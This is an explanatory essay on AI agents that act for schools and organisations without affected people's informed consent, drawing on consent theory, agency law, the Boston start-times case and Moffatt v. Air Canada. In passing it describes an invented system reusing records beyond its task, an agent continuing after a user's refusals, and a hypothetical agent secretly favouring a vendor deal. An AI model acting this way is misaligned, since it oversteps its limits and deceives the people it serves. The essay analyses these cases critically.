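# AI systems that act for people in schools and organisations without their informed consent

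## What it means for an AI to act for people who have not agreed

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or changing records, rather than only giving advice. Schools, companies and public bodies increasingly use AI for administration, and some of these systems can now act in an institution's name. Their actions affect people who gave them no instructions, such as a teacher whose timetable changes or a parent who gets a letter. Often those people have not agreed to this use of AI, and sometimes nobody in the institution has decided on it either. Medical ethics, organisational economics and law all bear on when it is acceptable for an AI to act without that agreement.

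Alder Road is an invented secondary school with 900 pupils and 60 teachers. In September the deputy head asks an AI system to draft the timetable and gives it the staff records it needs, which cover subjects, contracted hours and past absences. The draft is good, and she moves a few classes before publishing it. In November, after a software update, the system starts arranging cover by itself. When a teacher phones in sick, it picks a colleague and messages her that she is taking the class. In January it writes to the parents of pupils with poor attendance in the head's name, which the head had told the office in passing that the system could do. In March the school has to lose three posts. The deputy asks the system to plan next year's timetable on a smaller budget, and it returns a ranking of staff for redundancy. The head signs the ranking and sends it to the governors as her proposal.

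People at Alder Road never decided at a meeting that an AI should do any of this. Each step saved someone an afternoon of work, and nobody behaved outrageously.

### Advising, deciding and acting

In September the system advises, putting forward a draft that the deputy is free to throw away. Deciding means settling which option the school takes, and acting means carrying it out. By November the system does both, since it chooses who covers and it sends the notice. In January the head has decided in general terms that certain parents should get a letter, and the system acts on that decision, filling in the particulars. The March ranking looks like advice again, because it changes nothing until somebody signs it, but whether it stays advice depends on what the head does with it.

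Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, draws a similar distinction between assistive systems, which leave action under direct human control, and agentic ones, which carry out activities on a user's behalf. The distinction is useful, but on its own it would class the redundancy list as harmless. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes why that conclusion would be premature. In one arrangement, staff can question a system's recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, which may use identical software, the same recommendations become default assignments, and the burden of explanation shifts to employees, who must justify overriding them.

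*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, treats proposing, recommending, approving, executing and stopping as separate permissions, which an organisation assigns for each action. An AI can be given routine and reversible actions fairly freely, while costly or hard-to-reverse ones may need stronger authorisation. For example, a school can correct a mistaken cover notice by phone before the lesson, but a redundancy is much harder to undo.

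A principal is the person or body an agent acts for. An affected person is someone whose work, schooling or interests the action changes, whether or not that person instructed the agent. The head is the principal for the January letters, and the parents and their children are the affected people. In November the principal is the school, and the affected person is the teacher who lost her free period. One person can be both. A teacher who has the system write her end-of-term reports is its principal for that task, but she is also an affected person in March, when she is on the list. An institution can have the principal's permission without the affected person's, and occasionally it has neither.

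### What informed consent requires

Medicine has the most detailed account of what a real agreement involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry describes informed consent as a legitimacy requirement: without it, a substantial intervention in a competent adult's body or private sphere is normally impermissible, even when it would do that adult good. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, set out the five elements on which most of the literature agrees. Writers differ over the last of them, which some call consent, some call decision and some leave out; in Faden and Beauchamp's own analysis it is authorisation. Applied to a teacher and the November cover notices, the five would come to this:

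- Disclosure: somebody tells her what the school proposes, namely that a system will choose who covers, and from which records.
- Understanding: she grasps it, which a line on page 30 of the staff handbook does not ensure.
- Voluntariness: she agrees without being under someone else's control, a harder condition to meet when the person asking is her employer.
- Competence: she is capable of making the decision. A teacher is; a pupil of eleven may not be, and then somebody else has to answer for him.
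- Authorisation: she gives permission, and does not merely go along.

Informed consent depends mainly on authorisation. Faden and Beauchamp do not think disclosure is strictly necessary, since a doctor who undergoes a procedure she knows well can give informed consent without anyone explaining it to her. But they insist that consent is more than compliance. A child who submits to a spanking from the principal yields to authority but does not permit the spanking. To authorise something is to use one's own right or power to give another person the right to act, and to take on some responsibility for what follows. *Informed Consent*, an encyclopedia entry, gives a seven-part list from Beauchamp and Childress that also separates deciding in favour of a plan from authorising it. The Alder Road teacher who covers a class because a message told her to has complied without authorising anything.

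Institutions also use "informed consent" in a weaker sense. Consent is "effective" when it satisfies whatever rules the institution applies, and effective consent and real authorisation can each exist without the other. Faden and Beauchamp, who use the term, give the example of a nineteen-year-old who, after long thought, agrees to give her twin a kidney in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. Her authorisation is genuine but has no legal effect. The opposite case, in which someone signs a form they did not understand, is more familiar. If every teacher at Alder Road clicked "accept" on an IT policy in August, the school may have effective consent to a good deal but real consent to very little of it.

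How far these conditions apply to a school is open to dispute. Faden and Beauchamp restrict their definition to medicine and research, and the requirement described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not cover trivial interventions. A timetable is a less serious intervention than surgery. Medicine is also a simpler case because the patient who undergoes an operation is the one who authorises it, whereas at Alder Road the head authorises a timetable that the teacher has to work to.

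### Three failures

Permission can fail at Alder Road in three ways, and each needs its own remedy.

In the case of the November cover notices, nobody authorised the AI. The feature arrived with an update, already switched on, and the school kept using the software. Mateescu lists authority that emerges from default settings or broad consent, without meaningful control by the user, among the typical failures of delegation, and argues that passive use of a system can never amount to a legitimate grant of authority. Telling the staff would not fix the problem, because somebody entitled to authorise the AI must first decide whether to do so.

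Somebody authorised the AI but did not tell the people affected. The head agreed to the January letters, though whether she could lawfully do so alone depends on the legal chain of authority above her. The parents believe that she wrote to them. A mother who replies with details of her daughter's illness thinks she is confiding in the head, and might have written something else, or nothing, had she known. The parents lack disclosure, and perhaps a chance to object.

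Sometimes a person authorises an AI for one task and it does another. The deputy gave the system absence records so that it could arrange classes, and in March those records help to decide who loses a job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consent always applies to an act under a certain description, so a man who lets a doctor touch him as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to being touched in general. "Arrange the classes" and "rank my colleagues" are different descriptions, even if the system does much the same computation for both. Mateescu asks for limits on scope for this reason, such as spending caps, restricted domains and points at which the system must seek fresh authorisation.

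This last failure is the hardest to prove. The deputy did ask for a timetable on a smaller budget, and the software's vendor could argue, with some reason, that ranking posts is part of answering that request. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a person may authorise broadly, under general guidelines, or narrowly, for one specific procedure. The broader the wording, the fewer actions go beyond it. The case also involves more than one failure, because nobody told the staff about the March ranking.

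### Formal and real authority

The head signed the redundancy list, so on paper she decided, but her signature doesn't show that she controlled the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions, whoever holds that right.

Their model has a boss with formal authority and a subordinate who looks for projects and proposes one. The boss can also investigate, which takes time. She learns enough to judge for herself with probability E, and the subordinate does with probability e. If the boss is informed, she picks the option she likes best. If she is not, she accepts the proposal, because choosing without information could easily turn out worse. The subordinate therefore decides the outcome with probability (1 − E)e. To use invented numbers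 for Alder Road, if the head learns enough to judge one question in five and the system has a workable proposal nine times in ten, the system's proposal decides the outcome in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, of cases, although the head signs off every one.

The model also explains why the boss does not check more. Let B be the value to her of her best option, and α the share of B she gets on average when the subordinate's favourite goes through. The gain from a little more checking is then proportional to (1 − αe)B. With α at 0.95 and e at 0.9, that is about 0.15B. When proposals are good and mostly suit the boss, checking is a poor use of her time, so a head whose system works well loses real authority fastest. This differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other available information shows it to be wrong, because the boss in the model is short of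 time and makes a sensible choice rather than a mistake.

Aghion and Tirole identify overload and urgency among the conditions that push a boss to rubber-stamp decisions, and a head teacher in March faces both. They distinguish this from forbearance, in which a superior who could judge a matter lets it pass because it is minor. She gives up her authority voluntarily and can take it back when something important comes along. The signature looks the same in both cases, but *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* offers a way to tell them apart. It treats approval as substantive only when the person approving can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation. If the head has a ranked list, no account of how the system produced it and a deadline on Friday, her approval meets none of these conditions.

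The model is about people, and not all of it applies to software. Its subordinate has career interests and works harder when the boss overrules him less, and neither is true of timetabling software. The gap in information does apply. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) extends the distinction between formal and real authority to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. Park also adds the vendor, a party the 1997 paper did not need. In his scenario experiments, an open-weight model was much less able to change its recommendation in response to legitimate context after alignment training (the fine-tuning by which a vendor steers a model towards values such as safety and honesty). Some of the control the head has lost may therefore lie with a company whose choices she cannot see or renegotiate.

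### What schools and universities use AI for now

Alder Road is further along than most real schools seem to be. The best figures come from New Zealand, where the Education Evaluation Centre's *Ready or not* (2026) surveyed 472 school leaders early in the year. Of these, 93 per cent used AI in their work. The uses were lopsided:

| Task | Share of leaders using AI for it |
|---|---|
| Drafting and refining communications | 80% |
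| Summarising information | 70% |
| Generating school policies and guidance | 47% |
| Monitoring student achievement | 35% |
| Timetabling | 18% |
| Scheduling meetings | 15% |
| Monitoring attendance | 14% |
| Budgeting | 9% |

When leaders did use AI for work such as timetabling, they mostly gave it small, well-defined tasks and stressed that they reviewed the output. The Education Evaluation Centre nonetheless classed about three in four schools as "unplanned" in their approach to AI. These schools resemble Alder Road, except that their AI did not act autonomously.

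In England, the National Education Union's *State of education* survey of 9,408 teachers found that 76 per cent used AI in their daily work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier, mainly to make teaching resources. Evidence on back-office use is more limited. Wielar and Andrews (2026), in *Exploring multi-academy trust approaches to artificial intelligence*, drew on two roundtables held in late 2025 with leaders of academy trusts, the charities that run groups of state schools. Participants described AI that matches invoices, drafts policies and flags pupils with poor attendance, as well as early work on agents that combine school records with government guidance and safeguarding information. One said AI is "pretty hard not to use" because it is built into everyday tools. Wielar and Andrews also found little clarity about how trusts should make decisions about AI.

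*AI has moved into universities' engine room*, an opinion article by Smith, describes class-scheduling algorithms, application filters, late-night chatbots and dashboards that grade students by risk. It offers observations but no data. Smith doubts that most universities could produce a single list of the AI they run, and he notes that vendors add "smart" features in standard upgrades, which bypass existing oversight. Alder Road got its cover notices through an upgrade of this kind.

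None of this shows how often schools have handed decisions over to AI. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use "delegation" only when a person adopts an AI's output into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or little thought. They concede that most studies measure intentions or self-reported use, not delegation in this sense. The 80 per cent of New Zealand leaders who draft letters with AI could include some who rewrite every line and others who send the draft unchecked.

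### Five views

People can agree on all the facts about Alder Road and still disagree about what, if anything, went wrong there. Five views divide them:

- The school must ask the people affected before an AI acts on them, and their silence does not count as a yes.
- A valid mandate is enough: once somebody with the right to decide has authorised the AI within clear limits, teachers and parents need not each agree.
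- Some decisions, redundancy probably among them, must stay with people, whoever has consented and however well the AI performs.
- Delegation serves people better wherever an AI does the work more reliably or more fairly than overstretched staff would, and refusing it has victims too.
- Separate permissions can add up to a loss of human control, even if every one of them was reasonable on the day somebody gave it.

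## The view that affected people must be asked first

Adults normally decide who may use their time, read their letters or pass on their records. They give up some of this control when they join an institution. When a teacher at Alder Road takes the job, she accepts that somebody else will tell her which room to be in at ten o'clock, but she does not agree to let an AI pick her for cover or rank her for redundancy. On this view, the school needs her agreement before it lets an AI do either.

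### Kind masters

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2024) explains why such a power might be objectionable even when nobody abuses it. He starts with a Roman slave whose master is kind. The master never stops him from doing as he likes, yet the slave is unfree because he can do so only as long as the master is willing. Pettit's modern parallel is an employee whose boss may fire her at will. He also imagines a person who finds every door open, but with a doorkeeper who could shut any of them.

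In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one agent dominates another when it has the power to interfere in the other's choices more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. Interference means removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. He calls the freedom that domination takes away non-domination.

If the November system at Alder Road spreads cover evenly and spares anyone with a sick child at home, the staff have little to complain about in any given week. But their free periods now depend on settings that the office or the vendor can change without asking them. In Pettit's account, only people and organisations can dominate, so the complaint is against the school or the vendor rather than the software. They must also know what they can do, so an office that has not noticed the update does not, strictly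 speaking, have this kind of power yet. The head has it once she finds out about the feature and leaves it on.

People can be under someone's power without knowing it. Pettit argues that someone who learns afterwards that another person could have interfered in her life will see that she was less free at the time than she thought. That fits the parents who got the January letters. Sending the letters was also actual interference, because misrepresenting an option counts as interference, and a mother who writes back has a false picture of what her reply will do.

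Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, thinks the more serious wrong is subordination, or standing below another person in a hierarchy. As Pettit describes the theory, subordination exists only between individual people, and only when they are aware of it. A parent who never learns about the AI would not be subordinated by it, so the theory applies less to hidden uses.

Pettit's argument covers only basic liberties, the choices a person needs in order to live well in her society. He includes managing one's own affairs among them, but he thinks trivial penalties may need no safeguard. That exception might cover a lost free period, but not a lost job. His remedy is more awkward for the view that people must be asked. He relies on employment law, unions and shared control over decisions, rather than individual consent, to make people secure enough to look one another in the eye without good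 reason for fear or deference. A teacher who clicked "yes" in September and cannot take it back is as exposed in March as a colleague whom nobody asked. The argument therefore shows that people need some control over the power they are subject to, and consent gives them that control only if they can withdraw it.

### Consenting for somebody else

An agent usually gets its permission from the person who sets it up, who at Alder Road is the deputy head. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on always-present AI assistants, argues that the person an agent acts for cannot consent on behalf of the colleagues, relatives, visitors or bystanders who appear in the same channels.

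OpenClaw is an autonomous agent that people connect to their accounts and tools. When one user links it to a shared mailbox, team calendar or Slack workspace, it can combine the messages and schedules of everyone there. The settings record what that user has connected but not whether colleagues have agreed. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) calls this "asymmetric consent".

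Those colleagues may also have no way to complain. The person who needs a remedy is often not the one who gave permission. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but the third parties rarely got notice, standing, an identifier for the action or a way to challenge it.

The deputy's permission is not the staff's consent, and the school can say its staff agreed only if it asked them. A defender of the deputy could say that managers have always made decisions about their colleagues, and nobody expects them to get the agreement of all sixty first. That may well settle the separate question of whether the school had authority to act.

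### Proposals from 2026

The most detailed proposal comes from medicine, in Brown and Yamoah's *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which is about AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa. They report that in Tanzania, software screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis where no trained reader is available. Nobody tells patients that a computer has read their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and patients have no formal way to ask for a clinician's opinion.

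Brown and Yamoah propose "agent-aware informed consent". A patient would learn, in plain words and her own language, that:

- a computer system rather than a clinician has analysed her data;
- it works from patterns learned from data, not from individual clinical judgement;
- she has the right to ask for a human to review the result.

They add that no AI output should be final and unreviewable, and they would rather have a health worker say a sentence aloud than hand over a long form. They present these ideas as hypotheses and have not tested them on patients. Despite its name, the proposal is closer to notice and appeal than to asking permission. They mention a patient's right to refuse elsewhere, but they leave it off the list of things she should be told.

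Other proposals focus on disclosure. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) would require agents to disclose whom they act for and why, and online platforms to disclose how they treat agents. It otherwise supports delegation, arguing that users should ordinarily be able to reach services through an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) interprets European transparency duties as covering people other than the user, such as someone who receives an email from an agent. It concedes that a company whose agents have access to many tools will struggle to identify and notify everyone affected.

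Under rules like these, the January letters would say that an AI had written them on the head's behalf. The mother would no longer be mistaken about who wrote to her, but the school would still not have asked her anything.

People seem to want more than to be notified, at least when the agent is their own. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI about 45 tasks an agent might do for them. In their written answers, participants often favoured letting the AI do much of the work while they kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. They were less willing to delegate in professional and health matters than in travel or communication. But they were judging agents that would serve them, and someone who likes an agent that answers her email may feel differently about one that her employer uses to allocate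 her work.

### Boston's school start times

Boston's 2017 attempt to change its school hours by algorithm shows how a large consultation can still leave people feeling that nobody asked them. The city's 125 public schools opened in three waves, at roughly 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, so that each bus could serve several schools. *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that nearly three-quarters of secondary pupils started at or before 8 a.m., which paediatricians consider too early for teenagers, while a third of elementary pupils did not get out until 4:10 p.m.

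The district held an open competition, which a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. According to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), the team designed its algorithm to start high schools later, let young children finish earlier, support children with special needs, lower bus costs and spread start times more fairly between racial groups. The algorithm did in about thirty minutes a job that had typically taken weeks, and the district stood to save up to $15 million.

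The first two rows below come from *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered*. The rest are figures that Superintendent Tommy Chang gave to parents, as reported in GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017).

| Group | Before | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary pupils starting after 8 a.m. | 27% | over 94% |
| Elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. | 33% | 15% |
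| White elementary pupils starting before 8 a.m. | 10% | just under half |
| Latino elementary pupils starting before 8 a.m. | 27% | just under half |
| Black elementary pupils starting before 8 a.m. | 31% | just under half |

The plan removed the racial gap in early starts, but it also gave more young children in every group an early start. According to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017), the officials' reason was that later high-school hours would have raised transport costs unless elementary hours became earlier.

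About 10,000 pupils, relatives and staff had taken part in the consultation, through 17 community meetings and other outreach. The School Committee approved the plan on 6 December, and the list of new times came out the following evening. WBUR (2017) reported that times would change at 105 schools, or 84 per cent, and 17 elementary schools would move by two hours or more. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) describes a family whose three-year-old's school was to open at 7:15 instead of 8:30.

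Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and five city councillors asked the district to reconsider. The local branch of the NAACP, the civil-rights organisation, objected that parents of colour were more likely to hold inflexible, low-wage jobs and could not easily adapt to a school day that ended at 1:15 or 1:55. In WHDH's *Boston Public Schools announce they will not change school start times*, one mother said the new hours would have made it hard to find a job that fitted around school pickup.

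Chang withdrew the new times on 22 December. In his letter, which the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke* prints in full, he maintained that the schedule would have met its academic goals but said it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The district kept the algorithm's bus routing, which cut close to 50 routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year.

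Before December, Boston families had discussed the plan's aims without seeing clearly how it would affect them. According to The Regulatory Review, the consultation had not properly explained how the changes would affect pupils' schedules, and families had no chance to try out the model. Boston is good evidence that agreeing to a principle is not the same as agreeing to its results. A parent can support later starts for teenagers, for example, and still refuse a 7:15 start for her own three-year-old.

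The case is much weaker evidence that each family should have had to consent. Parents within the same school wanted opposite things, and officials called it "mathematically impossible" to satisfy everyone. The families who would have gained from the change had not consented to its withdrawal either. Members of the MIT team noticed that most of the critics came from wealthier parts of the city, although the NAACP's opposition shows that the objections went wider. The algorithm was also not acting as an agent, since officials adopted its plan and then withdrew it.

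People drew different lessons from the affair at the time. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito recalls that the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts asked him to co-sign an article calling for more democratic use of algorithms in public policy. He thought families would have accepted the schedule if they had understood its aims. This is a claim about hypothetical consent, since the families had refused.

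### Four objections

Staff and pupils are badly placed to refuse. The head who asks teachers for consent also signs off redundancies, and an eleven-year-old may not understand what he is refusing. Their consent could even make things worse, because the school could cite it against anyone who complains. Defenders of consent can reply that pressure is a reason to distrust a "yes" but hardly a reason to stop asking. That is fair, but the school still needs a way to get a real answer. It could make refusing easier by having the office phone teachers who decline automated cover, as it did before, without telling the head who they are. A parent can answer for a young pupil, though parents also depend on the school's goodwill. Where the school cannot offer an alternative, as in a redundancy exercise, it probably cannot get meaningful individual consent, and staff need some other protection.

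A shared timetable raises a different problem. If each of sixty teachers could block it, Alder Road would never have one, and the teachers with the best hours would have the most reason to block a change. Under Boston's old schedule, Black elementary pupils were about three times as likely as white pupils to start before 8 a.m., and requiring every family's consent to any change would have kept that unfair schedule in place.

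This objection seems decisive against an individual veto over shared arrangements. Pettit's theory does not support such a veto either, since his basic liberties are choices that everyone can exercise at once. He offers a "tough-luck test" for collective decisions, under which those who lose should have reason to put it down to bad luck rather than to a hostile or indifferent will. He designed the test for governments, but it also suits a school timetable. Individual consent can still apply to anything the school can handle separately for each person. Alder Road cannot run sixty timetables, but it can leave one teacher's absence records out of the system or have a person write to one family.

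Evidence suggests that people who are repeatedly asked for permission often stop reading the requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a test of a new permission system for AI agents, only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to dismiss them. The sample was small and recruited through mailing lists and LinkedIn, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found a similar pattern among software practitioners, who described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. One had refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts, compares repeated permission requests to cookie banners,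 which people came to click through out of habit instead of giving informed consent.

Asking less often may help. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* lets a user state a rule once, such as never sending a particular tax document to anyone, and reuses earlier consent where it applies. It allowed 41.9 per cent of the agent's tool uses without a new prompt, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it to the standard prompts. However, all of them were deciding about their own agents. Nobody has asked the teachers at Alder Road even once. But a parent who heard from every institution about every AI it ran would soon stop reading, so a school should ask only about actions that matter.

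The last objection is that nobody can foresee what an open-ended agent will do. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of an agent that gives the user's address to one provider while booking a restaurant table. The booking fails and the agent tries another restaurant, which the user might have preferred, but the first provider already has the address. If the user withdraws consent halfway through, a second agent may carry on anyway. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes an "autonomy trap", in which people consent to a use of their data that later narrows their options in ways they could not have understood when they agreed. The reuse of absence records in Alder Road's redundancy ranking is a similar surprise.

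People who cannot predict everything an AI system will do can still consent to limits on it instead of to particular actions. A teacher might agree that the system may use her absence records to arrange cover this school year and for nothing else. That rules out using them to rank staff for redundancy, even if she never foresaw that use. Limits work less well once information has left the school, because withdrawing consent does not bring it back, so there is good reason to ask before the first disclosure.

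### Substitutes for individual consent

Notice with a right to object is the least demanding substitute for asking first. The school tells people what the AI will do and goes ahead unless they complain. Silence then counts as a "yes", which this view rules out, so the method suits small actions that the school can easily reverse. People also need time to object, and a teacher who gets a cover notice at 8:50 for a 9:00 lesson has too little. Her objection must also reach somebody who can change that decision. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that a system can have both user controls and a complaints channel without connecting either to the action in dispute.

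Consultation works better when people can see their own results in a draft. The Regulatory Review suggests that Boston families could have worked with a trial version of the model and a tool showing how changing one family's or neighbourhood's result would affect everyone else. Families might then have chosen a more stable but somewhat less fair schedule. Officials still make the decision, though, and can listen to 10,000 people without changing their plans.

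Collective bargaining brings staff closer to being able to refuse. A teacher who would not dare object to the redundancy ranking on her own can object through her union, and Pettit lists the right to unionise among the protections against domination at work. Bargaining does little for parents and pupils, who usually have no equivalent body. A union's members can also want different things. When Boston dropped its plan, the teachers' union welcomed the news but admitted that the decision would be difficult for schools with late finishes and for families who had been happy about later high-school starts. A redundancy ranking would divide members more sharply, because one teacher keeps her post when another loses hers.

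Renewed consent addresses changes made after people first agreed. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording consent between software agents, describes agents that keep working under old terms after the services they use have changed their policies. The November update at Alder Road raised a similar problem. Vendors update software constantly, and if every update came with a request, people would click through out of habit again. The school could instead ask again when the system gains a new kind of action, a new use for people's records or a new group of people to act on.

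## The view that a valid mandate is enough

Institutions have always acted through delegates. A head teacher has office staff write some of her school's letters, and parents do not expect her to consult them first. On this view, an AI agent can be another delegate. It needs a mandate, a grant of authority that states who gave it, what it covers, how long it lasts and how to withdraw it. The AI's action is legitimate if the person who gave the mandate was entitled to give it and others can trace the action back to the mandate, even if the teacher or parent affected never agreed.

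The view is easy to apply to a shared timetable, where requiring each person's consent is unworkable, and it holds software to no higher standard than a human manager. Whether software or a manager arranges cover, a teacher can expect only that whoever or whatever does it has been given that job, and that somebody will hear her complaint if the result is bad.

Alder Road still fails this test in November, January and March. The head's passing remark gave the January letters some authority, but it left no record of which parents and letters it covered, or for how long.

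### Agency law in a school office

The law of agency governs what happens when one person, the principal, authorises another, the agent, to act for her. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares American agency law with how computer scientists think about AI agents, mainly in online shopping. The details of agency law differ between countries, but the main ideas also apply in a school.

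Actual authority is the authority the principal has given the agent. Suppose the head tells the office manager to book a supply teacher for up to £200 a day. The manager also has implied authority over unstated details, such as which agency to ring, as long as she reasonably understands them as part of the job. If she overspends, she may have to make up the difference. In Riedl and Desai's example, an agent with a limit of $100 for an overnight delivery spends $150 and owes the extra $50.

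Apparent authority protects outsiders. Suppose someone with the title "business manager" books a coach using a school email signature and a purchase order. The coach company can usually hold the school to the booking, even if the head had privately told her not to book coaches, because the school gave her the title and the signature. The January letters went out in the head's name, and any parent would have taken them as authorised. If one of them had wrongly promised a pupil a later exam date, the school could hardly defend itself by saying that the head never approved that sentence.

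A principal can also approve an act after the event (ratification). The act then counts as if she had authorised it from the start, provided she knew the important facts when she approved it. A head who learns in December how the system chooses people for cover, and deliberately keeps it running, may well have ratified it, though much depends on how much she knew. This is hard to reconcile with Mateescu's position that passive use can never amount to a legitimate grant. Ratification settles who is responsible for the November notices, but it doesn't help a teacher who has already lost her free periods. A school that regularly relied on it would be approving decisions only after software updates had put them into effect.

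An agent normally needs the principal's permission, express or implied, to sub-delegate (pass her authority on to another), because the principal chose her for her own judgement. The head who asked the deputy for a timetable may not have meant to let the deputy hand the task to a machine. Public bodies face extra limits on delegating their powers.

Human agents also owe a duty of loyalty. An agent who has $10,000 to buy widgets and finds them for $9,000 cannot keep the difference. Riedl and Desai think AI agents could break this rule without anyone noticing. A shopper asks for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450 but buys it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The shopper gets what she asked for and never learns about the cheaper offer. At Alder Road, the equivalent would be a cover system that sends unfilled lessons to a supply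 agency that pays the software vendor a commission.

However, a loyal AI owes loyalty only to the party it acts for. If it served the head or the school perfectly, a teacher on the redundancy list would have no grounds to complain that it had failed to look after her.

### Where software differs from a human agent

A human agent agrees to act under the principal's control and knows that she could lose her job or be sued if she exceeds her authority. An outsider can sue her too, because by acting for a principal she implicitly promises that she has the authority to do so. Timetabling software makes no such promise, has no money and cannot be sued. When it exceeds its authority, the school, the vendor or the person dealing with it bears the loss.

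Kolt (2026), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, doubts that the usual remedies for unreliable agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work on AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. A school that sends a few cover notices a day can monitor them, but a company whose agents take thousands of actions an hour would find that harder.

It may also be unclear whose agent the software is. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that trainers, hosts, application developers and users jointly shape what an AI agent does, whereas agency law assumes one principal and one agent. It also argues that AI agents cannot fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience that American law imposes on human agents. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) thinks current agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with the "shadow principals" behind an AI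 agent, but she would adapt the law rather than abandon it.

Defenders of mandates can accept nearly all of this. They can say that software does not have to owe duties if the people who deploy it do. The school would be responsible for its AI, as it is for its website or fire doors.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer for what its chatbot had told him. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The chatbot told him that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that they could not. Moffatt paid full price for flights in both directions and applied for the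 reduction six days after the first booking. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the parties could not settle.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

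The decision carries limited legal weight. In an email to a legal discussion list, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The tribunal decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that causes loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. It did not consider what authority the chatbot had.

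The case supports the view that an organisation cannot blame its software, but it supports less strongly the view that a mandate makes an AI's action legitimate. Air Canada had to pay although it had never authorised the answer, so an institution can be answerable without giving a mandate. Moffatt won because the information was false and cost money, so a teacher who receives an accurate but unwelcome cover notice has no similar claim.

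### Authenticated delegation

A tribunal can decide afterwards who pays, but a school would rather know beforehand whether an agent has permission. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose a way for computers to check this. Their design extends two widely used standards, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one online service access to her data in another, as when a calendar reads her flight times from an airline. OpenID Connect adds information about who the user is. In both, services exchange tokens, which are small data files that a recipient can verify.

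At Alder Road, the process would work like this:

1. The deputy logs in to an OpenID provider, the service that confirms people's identities. It issues a user ID token that identifies her, as in an ordinary login.
2. She registers the cover system with the provider. An agent-ID token then identifies that particular agent and can also describe its abilities and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two tokens and so ties this agent to this user. It can state the agent's goal, the limits on what it may do, an expiry time, a way to revoke it and a web address for logs.
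4. The agent presents its credentials to a service such as the timetable database. The database checks the signature, confirms that the user and agent tokens are valid, and compares the request with the permitted scope before it gives access.

If the deputy cancels the delegation token, a service that checks the token's status will reject the agent, but one that relies on an old check may still accept it. South and colleagues warn that an agent could present its token directly and skip the full login process, which would be quicker but would weaken the guarantee that the token is still current.

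South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks ("arrange cover") from limits on resources ("read this week's timetable"). They would build on resource limits because ordinary software can enforce them reliably. Instructions in plain English are easier to write, but an AI may misread them or an attacker may persuade it to ignore them. South and colleagues therefore suggest that a user describe the limits in her own words, a language model turn them into formal rules, and the user review the rules before they take effect. They acknowledge that she may miss a translation error, and that old instructions can stop fitting when the school adds records or systems.

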